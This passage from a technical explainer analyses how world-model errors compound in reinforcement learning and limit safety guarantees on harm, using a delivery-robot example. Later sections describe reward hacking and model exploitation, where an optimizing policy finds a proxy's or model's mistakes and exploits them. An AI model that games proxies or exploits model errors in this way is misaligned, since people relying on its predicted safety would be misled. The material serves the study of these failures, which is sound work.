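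The usual proof multiplies the model error at each step by the full range of the remaining reward, so summing over H steps gives a factor of H. Wang and colleagues replace the range with the variance caused by that step. These one-step variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most ¼ when the total lies between 0 and 1, however many steps the trajectory has.

A fixed one-step error can still cause harm over long runs. With δ = 0.001, the robot on the ledge falls within 1,000 steps with probability 63%. But the number of logged trajectories engineers need stays the same as trajectories get longer, because longer trajectories contain more data about each step. If a robot stands on the ledge for 1,000 logged runs and never falls, its probability of falling in another run of the same length is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, whether a run lasts ten steps or a thousand.

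The assumptions matter more when we replace reward with harm, which Wang and colleagues believe is possible but do not prove.

The total harm over a trajectory has to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of a catastrophe meets this condition if harm is 1 at the step when the agent first enters the road and 0 at every other step. Harm that builds up over H steps has to be divided by H first, so converting the bound back to the original units multiplies it by H.

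The transition rule must also be the same at every step, so that data from different times can be pooled, and the true world must be one of the M candidates. If no candidate can represent ice on the ramp, the guarantee does not apply.

The variance term is small when the comparison policy rarely causes a catastrophe, because a policy with catastrophe probability q has variance q(1−q). With C·log(M/p) = 20, N = 10,000 and q = 0.001, the variance term is about 0.0014 and the other term is 0.002. With q = 0.5, the variance term would be about 0.022. But like the two-gap inequality, the bound limits only regret, in this case relative to policies that the logs cover well.

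Finally, the planning has to be pessimistic or optimistic. The offline method is pessimistic. Applied to harm, it would find each policy's highest predicted harm across all the models kept, then pick the policy for which that number is lowest. As long as the true world is among those models, the policy's true harm cannot exceed its highest predicted harm. The online method is optimistic and plans with the most favourable model that still fits the data. It would send the robot up the ramp as long as any plausible model predicts a safe drive. The theorem then limits the total loss during learning, but it does not prevent the robot from sliding into the road while it learns about the ice.

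### Unstable systems and imitation

Simchowitz and colleagues study the opposite case in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The error is in the policy instead of a world model, but it propagates along the trajectory in the same way. They prove that when the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

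Error can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their theorem covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same noise in every state. It describes a family of problems in which a learner can match the expert's actions to within about ε on the recorded states. But any smooth policy of this kind will, on some of these problems, have an error of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴε after H steps, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

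The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own world but would destabilize the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert makes one of the two worlds unstable, and its small errors then multiply. The theorem applies to any policy of this form, however it was produced, so fitting a world model to the same recordings and planning in it would not help.

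This is consistent with the simulation lemma, in which growth is at most quadratic, because the two results measure error differently. Simchowitz and colleagues note that compounding is at most polynomial when the learner's actions exactly match the expert's most of the time, which is realistic for discrete choices such as chess moves. With continuous actions, a learner can come within 1/n of the expert everywhere and still never match exactly. As in the millimetre example, error under the stricter measure, which counts any mismatch, grows slowly but is already at its maximum from the start.

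The same paper describes ways to avoid this problem. If the true dynamics are stable under the learned policy, the error during execution is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the length of the task. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent the problem. In simulations of the hard stable system, policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) did much better than ordinary copying. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that chunking relies on the system being stable without feedback. In unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change, for example by adding noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings include recoveries.

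### Growth measured in learned models

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how error compounds in learned models of a four-rotor drone. It divided a model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it receives the true past states at every step. For a standard model that predicts the next state directly, this ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached about 2.4 after 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, compared with about 1.4 for the paper's latent model. Between steps 30 and 60, the error added per step rose from about 0.14 to 0.23 in the standard model and from 0.06 to 0.11 in the latent one. The latent model added less than half as much error per step, but that amount grew at least as fast in relative terms. Two readings per model are thin evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the drone's dynamics determine the growth rate and the model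 determines the size of the error.

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of model on simple simulated physics. One of them, MoSim, approximates the equations of motion, and its error was small at first but grew exponentially. The errors of the other three changed less with the horizon, but that isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that is already badly wrong has little room to get worse. On a task with a spinning object, MoSim's mean squared error over 90 steps was 0.63, while a recurrent network's was 342. Errors on this task fell late in the run, probably because the object came to rest, which makes its future easy to predict whatever happened before.

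Long predictions can be usable in some environments. The method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* routinely trains on simulated runs of 64 to 512 steps and performs about as well as leading methods that rely on short runs.

### The environment sets the rate

Many versions of the Lipschitz bound, including the one in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), contain the learned model's multiplier. This suggests that training a smoother model could slow the growth of error. Asadi and colleagues tried this by limiting the size of the network's weights on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. An intermediate limit led to the best policies.

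More smoothing cannot keep helping, because it eventually makes the model's one-step predictions less accurate. Two positions on the raised path that start 1 metre apart are 1.1 metres apart after one step in the world, but at most 0.9 metres apart in a model with multiplier 0.9. At least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 10 centimetres or more, a hundred times the original millimetre. In general, a model with one-step error Δ can understate the stretching of a distance d by at most 2Δ, so an accurate model of an environment that drives states apart must drive them apart too.

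The growth rate therefore depends on whether the environment, under the deployed policy, brings nearby states together or drives them apart. A more accurate model starts with a smaller error but cannot change this rate. The policy can slow the growth, as steering does on the raised path, or speed it up, as the imitators do in the stable systems of Simchowitz and colleagues.

Engineers can measure the rate without any world model by disturbing the system slightly and tracking how far it departs from an undisturbed run. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, did this in twelve simulated robot-manipulation tasks, adding a small error to one action and replaying the rest unchanged. Over 24 steps, the difference between the two runs clearly grew in 3% to 31% of the tested states and clearly shrank in at most 5.5%, depending on the task and how the states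 were chosen. In the rest, it changed by less than a factor of two or the direction was uncertain. Over the first 8 steps alone, it clearly grew in 40% to 85% of the states. Errors typically rose quickly and then levelled off, so a rate fitted to a short test would badly overstate the error after a long run. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the error shrink. Goyal's policies had learned mostly from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

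## Error measured on the data and error where the policy goes

A bound on harm also requires a value for the model's one-step error, whatever the growth rate. Training and validation losses measure only the average error over the logged situations, so they hardly limit the uniform error δ.

Two models can have the same average error on the data, say 0.0001, when the first is off by 0.0001 in every state and action and the second is exact except in a region that holds 1 in 10,000 data points. In that region the second model is wholly wrong, with a total variation distance of 1. With γ = 0.99, the tight simulation lemma limits the gap between predicted and real harm to 0.98 out of 100 for the first model, whatever the policy. For the second model, the gap can reach 99 if the policy always acts in the bad region, because the error is then 1 at every step. Engineers who test the second model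 on 10,000 independent steps have a 37% chance of drawing none from that region and finding no error.

### The coverage ratio

Let ν(s,a) be the share of the data at state s and action a, and let d(s,a) be the share of its steps that the policy spends there, with the discount weights scaled to add up to 1. The coverage ratio, which theorists also call a concentrability coefficient, is the largest value of one divided by the other:

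C = max d(s,a)/ν(s,a).

Write e(s,a) for the total variation distance between model and world at that state and action. Then

error under the policy = Σ d·e = Σ (d/ν)·ν·e ≤ C · Σ ν·e = C × error on the data.

For the policy that always acts in the bad region, C is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, and the bound is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which equals the actual error. For the delivery robot, the icy ramp gives C = 0.05/0.0001 = 500 if no other ratio is larger. The error under the robot's policy (0.0145) is exactly 500 times the error on the data (0.000029).

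A bound on harm follows from the exact form of the simulation lemma, which adds up the one-step damage along a trajectory. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1−γ), and an error of e on one step does damage of at most γe/(1−γ), so

|real harm − predicted harm| ≤ γ · C · (error on the data)/(1−γ)².

For the ramp and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 144 out of 100, which is vacuous. As with the uniform bound, recovery tightens it. If a slide loses the robot 1 unit and the robot then carries on as before, the bound falls to about 1.4. This is close to the true figure because the robot drives up the ramp about five times in a hundred steps, each time with an unpredicted risk of 0.29.

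Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a tight bound of this kind on the regret of a planned policy. The bound contains one gap for the chosen policy and one for the policy it is compared with, each with its own coverage ratio. They consider the comparison policy's ratio inevitable, because no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time where there is little data. They see the chosen policy's ratio as the main drawback of training on one fixed batch of data.

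Engineers can limit C by collecting data evenly. If the robot tries each of its 2,000 combinations equally often, no policy can have a ratio above 2,000. But this requires being able to place the robot on any square, and the limit grows with the number of states and actions, so it is of little use for a robot that steers by camera images.

### Why the ratio is often unknown or infinite

The engineers can't calculate C before planning because they don't have a policy yet. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the optimal policy is unknown in advance, so practitioners can't compute its ratio exactly from data and instead use substitutes such as estimated density ratios.

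After planning, the engineers know the policy but not which states it will visit in the real world. They can partly avoid this problem by simulating the policy in the model, because the exact form of the lemma also works with the visits it makes there. They still have to estimate ν for rare situations from very few observations. Treating the steps as independent, ten ramp steps in 100,000 are compatible at 95% confidence with a true share between 0.005% and 0.018%, so the robot's C could be anything from about 270 to about 1,000.

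Now suppose the new policy spends 5% of its steps reversing down the ramp, which the robot never did in its logs. The policy that collected the data could still reverse there on as many as 0.003% of its steps, which would make C about 1,700. If it never does, C is infinite. The neural network still predicts what happens when the robot reverses, but any other prediction would have given the same error on the data, so the logs can't show whether this one is right.

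*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about the coverage ratio, C. If C is finite for the optimal policy, a learner can come close to that policy with an amount of data proportional to C. If C is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data.

The model can be accurate even when C is large. Suppose the back route passes through a gate that appears in only two logged steps. Its coverage ratio is then about 2,500, although the model is exact there. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses a less demanding ratio, which divides the model's error under the policy by its error on the data. This ratio is zero for the back route, but to calculate it the engineers would need to know the model's true error at the gate, where they have only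 two observations.

### Adding policy shift to model error

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the coverage ratio with a measure of how differently two policies act. Its bounds have the same form as those in later work, in which the true return is at least the return in the model minus a penalty. For harm, the equivalent bound is that the true harm is at most the predicted harm plus the penalty.

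The penalty depends on two quantities. The model error ε_m is the average total variation distance between model and world over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the worst time step. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting one. If no reward exceeds r_max, the penalty is

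2γ·r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ).

The proof uses the old policy in the real world as an intermediate step, because the model's error was measured only in that setting. Comparing the new policy with the old one in the real world adds one ε_π to the bound. Comparing the old policy in the real world with the new one in the model adds another ε_π and an ε_m. Each comparison brings in the squared horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

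With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the first fraction is 2 × 0.99 × 0.03/0.0001 = 594 and the second is 4, so the penalty is 598. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is vacuous. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a more careful proof halves the penalty to 299, which is still too large. For the published penalty to fall below 100, both errors must be below about 0.0017.

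Two thirds of the penalty comes from the policy shift. The penalty is still 400 when ε_m is zero, because a model with no error on the old policy's data can be wholly wrong wherever the new policy goes. The shift is also a maximum over states, so a deterministic policy that changes its action in a single state has ε_π = 1, as happens when the robot switches from the back route to the ramp. The bound can only be informative for policies that change their action probabilities very slightly in every state, a limit some training methods enforce.

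Luo and colleagues give a version in terms of KL divergence. For rewards up to 1, its model term is √2·γ·√KL/(1−γ)², where KL is the average over the data. The robot's average is 0.0001 × 0.78 = 0.000078, which makes the term more than 120 before any allowance for policy shift. The term is this large in large part because the square root turns a very small divergence into an error of nearly one in a hundred.

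### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues also analyse a way of relying on the model less. In a branched rollout, the simulation starts from a real state in the logs and runs the new policy in the model for only k steps. Many short runs replace a few long ones. Errors then have only k steps in which to compound, but the starting states come from older policies. The penalty becomes

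2·r_max[γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

The terms containing γᵏ shrink as the rollout gets longer, and the term containing k grows. With the same numbers as before, the penalty is 204 for k = 0, 208 for k = 1 and 245 for k = 10. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that their bound, taken literally, is best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

Smaller errors would not change this. One more step in the model lowers the shrinking terms by at most ε_π/(1−γ) and raises the growing term by at least 2ε_π/(1−γ), so by this bound even a model with ε_m = 0 is not worth using. This is because the growing term adds 2ε_π to ε_m to account for the model's unknown error in states that only the new policy reaches, and the bound assumes this error is as large as possible in all of them.

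To find out how large that error is in practice, Janner and colleagues trained a model on the states visited by one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model and measured the model's loss on each new policy. The loss rose as the policies moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. More data therefore made the model more accurate both on familiar states and on nearby unfamiliar ones.

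They used this to estimate the error under the new policy directly, as ε_m plus a measured slope times ε_π. The worst-case bound in effect sets the slope at 2. With the estimated error ε_m′ in the formula, the penalty is

2·r_max[γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m′/(1−γ)].

Now an extra step in the model lowers the penalty as long as ε_m′ is less than γᵏε_π. For the first step, the model's error under the new policy has to be smaller than the policy shift, which is only possible if the slope is below 1. With ε_π = 0.01 and ε_m′ = 0.005, the best rollout length is 69 steps, where the penalty is 169, compared with 200 without the model. The formula can help to choose a rollout length, but a penalty of 169 on a scale of 100 is too large to support a safety claim. Measuring ε_m′ also requires running the new policy in the real environment.

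In practice, short rollouts worked much better than the bounds suggest. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of a schedule that rose from 1 to 15 steps. 200-step rollouts did worse, although the model was still accurate enough for them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The model's predicted returns for a trained hopping policy correlated closely with the real returns, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. Janner and colleagues conclude that policies may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. However, their method kept training the model on new data from the current policy, so the result does not show what would happen with a model trained once and never updated.

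Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, keep the template but object to using one rollout length for every state. That assumes the model is equally accurate everywhere, which they call a fallacy. Their penalty uses the worst error within a trusted set of states, and a rollout stops when it leaves the set. They acknowledge that the ideal set cannot be computed because it depends on the true dynamics, so they approximate it with the states where several separately trained networks make similar predictions.

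### The same gap for ideal Bayesian agents

These problems also arise for an ideal Bayesian agent, which assigns a prior probability to every world it considers possible, updates perfectly, and never runs out of time or memory. Limited data and crude learning methods are therefore not their only causes.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. If such an agent's prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, then with probability 1 the total variation distance between the agent's forecast and the true distribution goes to zero as observations accumulate. This distance covers the whole infinite future, so it is a much stricter measure than a world model's one-step error.

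The proof uses the ratio of the true probability of the history so far to the probability the agent gave it. If the agent gave the true world a prior probability of w, this ratio cannot exceed 1/w. In general, the ratio converges to a finite, positive limit. Once further observations can hardly change it, the agent's probabilities for whatever comes next must be almost the same as the true ones.

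Without the condition on the prior, the agent's beliefs may never merge with the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.65, and the agent's prior is spread smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1. The long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.65, but the agent gives that exact value probability zero. The distance between its beliefs about the infinite future and the truth therefore stays at 1, even as its forecast for the next flip becomes accurate. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging.

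Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates two agents, one who initially expects heads 11% of the time and one who expects heads 89% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about 0.01, but their forecasts for the whole future still differ by 0.23. The second gap would take about 340,000 flips to fall to 0.01, by QuantEcon's approximation.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies merging to agents that act. The distance between predicted and real trajectories also limits the error in a policy's value. So if the agent considers the true world possible, its estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. This on-policy convergence does not extend to policies the agent doesn't follow, because the history contains no evidence about them.

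Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly off-policy beliefs can go wrong. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure.

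With their construction at a threshold of 0.1, the agent gives this punishing world a probability of about 91%. It expects at most 0.09 from any departure from the policy, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world and the rest of the prior give the same predictions, so no observation can change the 91%. The agent can therefore predict its own future very accurately while holding false beliefs about every other course of action.

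A robot whose model wrongly predicts that a safe ramp is dangerous would avoid the ramp forever, which wastes time but hurts nobody. Wrongly predicting that a dangerous action is safe matters more for harm. If the action looks useful for the current task, the robot tries it and learns from the accident. Otherwise, the error stays in the model until engineers use it to plan a different task.

Exploration can correct off-policy beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI. Under Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws one possible world from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves, roughly, that if there are infinitely many times at which an agent imitates another policy with at least some fixed positive probability, its predictions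 about that policy converge at those times. As with a finite coverage ratio, the agent has to take the other policy's actions often enough to see their results.

### Retraining on the new policy's own data

Engineers can act on the same idea by running the new policy, adding the results to the data, retraining the model and planning again. Ross and Bagnell turn this common practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. In each round, the algorithm takes half of its new data from a fixed exploration distribution, such as a human expert's behaviour, and half from the current policy, then refits the model to all the data collected so far.

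The current policy supplied half of its round's data, so its coverage ratio with respect to that data is at most 2. The engineers planned the policy with a model fitted to earlier rounds, so that model can still predict the new round badly. But Ross and Bagnell require a learning method whose error, averaged over many rounds, comes close to that of the best single model for all the data. The regret bound then includes only the comparison policy's coverage ratio, not the chosen policy's.

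Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In both hovering tasks, training on a fixed batch worked well with only one of three ways of collecting the data, while the iterative method worked well with all three. The policy it trained eventually hovered better than the expert controller that had supplied some of the data. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration.

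Recent work applies the same fix to much larger models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects the trajectories a planner produces and trains the model further on them, because the planner tends to choose action sequences unlike any in the expert data. *WorldSample* (2026) adapts a video model to robot tasks and finds that adding the robot's own attempts to the demonstrations makes the model's predicted videos of held-out real runs more accurate.

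The regret guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one chosen from it at random. It does not limit the harm that any one policy does while supplying data. For the helicopter's third task, a spinning manoeuvre, the first controller failed completely. During the hovering runs, Ross and Bagnell ended a training flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far. Straying did no damage in the simulator, but they ended the flight because a real helicopter would then have needed rescuing.

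On the icy ramp, retraining would work quickly. Ten drives have a 97% chance of including at least one slide, so the model's 1% estimate would soon look wrong. Suppose instead that a policy causes a catastrophe on one trip in 1,000 and the model predicts none. About 90% of the time, a hundred trips would pass without a catastrophe, and retraining on them would reinforce the model's mistake. The first observation to contradict the model would be the catastrophe itself, which takes 1,000 trips on average to occur.

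If the agent can't recover from the catastrophe, there is no next round. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that in general environments no agent can guarantee that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy in hindsight, shrinks to zero, because it may fall into a trap while learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment of a broad class must keep trying everything, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

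## How optimization selects the model's mistakes

The option that wins a search tends to look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions made by ranking options by their estimated value.

Suppose 1,000 policies would each cause a harm of 10 on a scale of 100, and the errors in their predicted harms are independent and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, by the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The optimizer therefore picks a policy with a predicted harm of about 3.5, though its true harm is 10. All the policies are equally harmful, so the error doesn't make the choice among them worse, but it can do damage if the engineers use the 3.5 to decide whether to deploy any policy at all.

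The effect is smaller when the options really differ in value. When three options are equally good, the winner looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original gave 0.22 and 0.05. At a spacing of two standard deviations, luck rarely decides the choice, because the best option wins 92% of the time.

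### More candidates, shared errors and heavier tails

The table shows how much better the winner looks than it is when all candidates are equally good, in standard deviations of the error.

| Distribution of errors | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Normal, correlation 0.9 between any two | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, independent | 6.5 | 13.4 |
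| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, independent | 8 | 81 |

With independent normal errors, the number grows very slowly as candidates are added. It is at most √(2 ln K) for K candidates, and only 6.45 for ten billion.

Correlation between the candidates' errors reduces this effect, because an error that all candidates share cannot change which one wins. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, only a fraction 1−ρ of the variance distinguishes the candidates, so the figure for independent errors is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Policies in a world model share errors whenever they visit the same states. If every route used the icy ramp, the model's mistake there would make all the predictions too low but would not favour any route.

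*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies candidates scored on the same test cases, whose scores may be correlated in any way. For normal scores, the bias in the winner's average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so using four times as many cases halves it. Running more simulations in a world model reduces simulation noise in this way, but it doesn't reduce the model's own mistakes.

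Heavy tails make extreme errors more common. For the t distribution in the table, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, so searching a thousand times as many candidates makes the winner's error ten times as large. Errors in predicted harm cannot exceed 100 on the robot's scale, but they follow a similar pattern when the model is exact almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Most policies then have no error, a few have a very large one, and a wider search is more likely to include one of those few.

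Tails also affect whether a harder search still finds better policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a score that is the sum of an option's true value and an independent error. The paper is about learned reward functions, but a predicted return can be split up in the same way. Suppose we accept only options that score above some threshold, and keep raising the threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the error has a very light tail, as a normal error does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. When both are normal with the same spread, half of any apparent advantage is real on average.

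Independence is a doubtful assumption for world models. Drivers who logged the robot's data may have avoided the icy ramp because it was dangerous, leaving the model with the least data where the harm is greatest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the real goal from cases where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that without the independence assumption, even light-tailed errors can make optimization harmful.

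Statisticians can correct for the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate toward the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the simplest case with normal distributions, if true harms vary with standard deviation 1 and the errors have standard deviation 2, the correction keeps only 1/(1+4), or a fifth, of each prediction's distance from the average. A predicted harm of 3 among policies that average 10 would become 8.6. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and one that treats all routes alike would not show that the ramp's prediction deserves less trust than the others.

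### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as a process in which a policy, while optimizing in a learned model, discovers transitions that the model misestimates and uses them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it without mentioning a search. Take two transition rules P and P̂, a reward function and a set of policies. The rules are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

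V(π) > V(π′) under P, and V̂(π′) > V̂(π) under P̂.

The delivery robot's ramp and back route are such a pair.

A model cannot reverse the order of any two policies if it gives every policy the same value (a trivial model) or ranks all policies in their true order (an equivalent model). The paper's main theorem implies that these are the only exceptions on any set of policies that contains an open set, where every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition rules is exploitable. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set.

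Two rankings can differ without a reversal if one has ties where the other does not. A model that treated a few similar policies as equally good and ranked all others correctly would be a harmless simplification, but the theorem shows that no such model exists on these sets. The theorem does not involve the model error δ, so even a model with δ = 0.000001 reverses some pair of policies unless its ranking is perfect.

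### The proof by gradients

In a finite Markov decision process, a policy's value comes from solving a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The value therefore has a gradient, which gives the direction of change in those probabilities that raises the value fastest.

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day. On the first it takes the icy ramp with probability x and otherwise waits, without risk, for someone to salt the ice. On the second it crosses a busy yard with probability y, with a 10% risk of an accident in both the model and the world, and otherwise stays put. The expected number of accidents per day is

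0.30x + 0.10y in the world, and 0.01x + 0.10y in the model.

The model correctly represents both actions as risky, but it gets the tradeoff between them wrong. If the engineers raise x by 0.1 and lower y by 0.1, expected accidents rise by 0.02 in the world but fall by 0.009 in the model, so the model ranks the new policy as safer than the old one when it is actually more dangerous.

The same thing happens at any policy where the two gradients are not parallel, because some direction improves one value and worsens the other. Small steps forward and back in that direction give a reversed pair. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a step along either one also gives a reversed pair.

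In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero in the open set. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, the gradients must then be parallel for all policies that give every action some probability, even outside the open set. Any change to a policy that leaves one value constant therefore leaves the other constant too, so one value is an increasing function of the other. The two rules then rank all policies identically, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that they are not equivalent.

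### Why good policies do not escape

Reversals can occur among policies that someone might deploy, not only among erratic or incompetent ones. The theorem covers the set of all policies within some margin of the best one, because value changes continuously and a slight change to a policy well inside the margin keeps it inside. It also covers nearly deterministic policies. If the robot must choose one action with probability at least 0.99 on every square, a policy that uses 0.995 everywhere can still have all its probabilities adjusted slightly.

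How much the choice among near-optimal policies matters depends on whether "near-optimal" is measured in the real world or in the model. If every policy in the set is within 1 unit of the best in the real world, choosing the wrong one loses at most 1 unit. Engineers who have only the model can select policies that are near-optimal in the model, but this does not limit how much the policies' real-world values differ.

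The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, such as the robot's 4⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Two models may happen to agree on every comparison in such a set, but engineers would have to show this for their own case.

### The parallel with reward hacking

The theorem extends a result about rewards from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Skalse, Howe and colleagues keep the transition rule fixed and compare a true reward with a proxy, the substitute that the system optimizes. The pair is hackable if one policy is better than another by the true reward but worse by the proxy. They proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

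One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, with a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans or skips each room for certain, this proxy produces ties but no reversals. Reversals become possible if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning just the attic half of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns an average of 0.5 points on both measures, while always cleaning just the kitchen earns 1 true point and 0 proxy points.

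Skalse and colleagues used the fact that a policy's value is the sum of how often it visits each state and action, weighted by reward. If two such sums never disagree over an open region, they must produce the same ranking. This argument fails for world models because changing the transition rule changes how often the policy visits each state and action. The gradient proof works for both rewards and world models, so the reward theorem follows from the new theorem.

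Every case of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking. If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, a proxy reward can produce the same wrong ranking under the real transition rule. For each state and action, this proxy equals the number of discounted visits by the policy that the model ranks higher, minus the number by the other. Not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. If one reward is given only for pressing a left button and another only for pressing a right one, the pair of rewards is hackable, but no error about the consequences of pressing a button can change the ranking, because the consequences do not affect the reward.

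Skalse and colleagues showed that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and shows that no similar guarantee holds for world models. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward in both of the task's states, one earns it in only one state, and one earns nothing in either. The policies rank in the same order under every transition rule, so every model is equivalent to the true one. This is a gap in the theory of exploitation, but no model in the example could mislead a planner.

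### How large a reversal can be

A reversal may be too small to matter. In the gradient argument, for example, the steps can be arbitrarily short, so the two policies can be almost identical. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" for a related reason, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a weaker one. Under this weaker definition, two transition rules are ε-exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ by more than ε under one rule and worse by more than ε under the other.

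If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both rankings as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H(ε,δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

This safe horizon follows from the tight simulation lemma, which limits the gap between any policy's predicted and real value to some G. In a reversal, the model predicts that one policy is better by more than ε, but the other is really better by more than ε. The two policies' gaps then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one gap exceeds ε. This cannot happen if G is at most ε, so setting G equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), always gives a somewhat shorter horizon, which is therefore also safe.

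| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Rule of thumb √(ε/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (the robot's model) | 2.9 steps | 1.9 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 100 steps |

A model that is a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about ten times as far, partly because a tolerance of ε = 1 is stricter over a longer horizon. It is 9% of the largest possible total for 11 steps but only 1% for 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest total, the same formula for G gives about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the accuracy.

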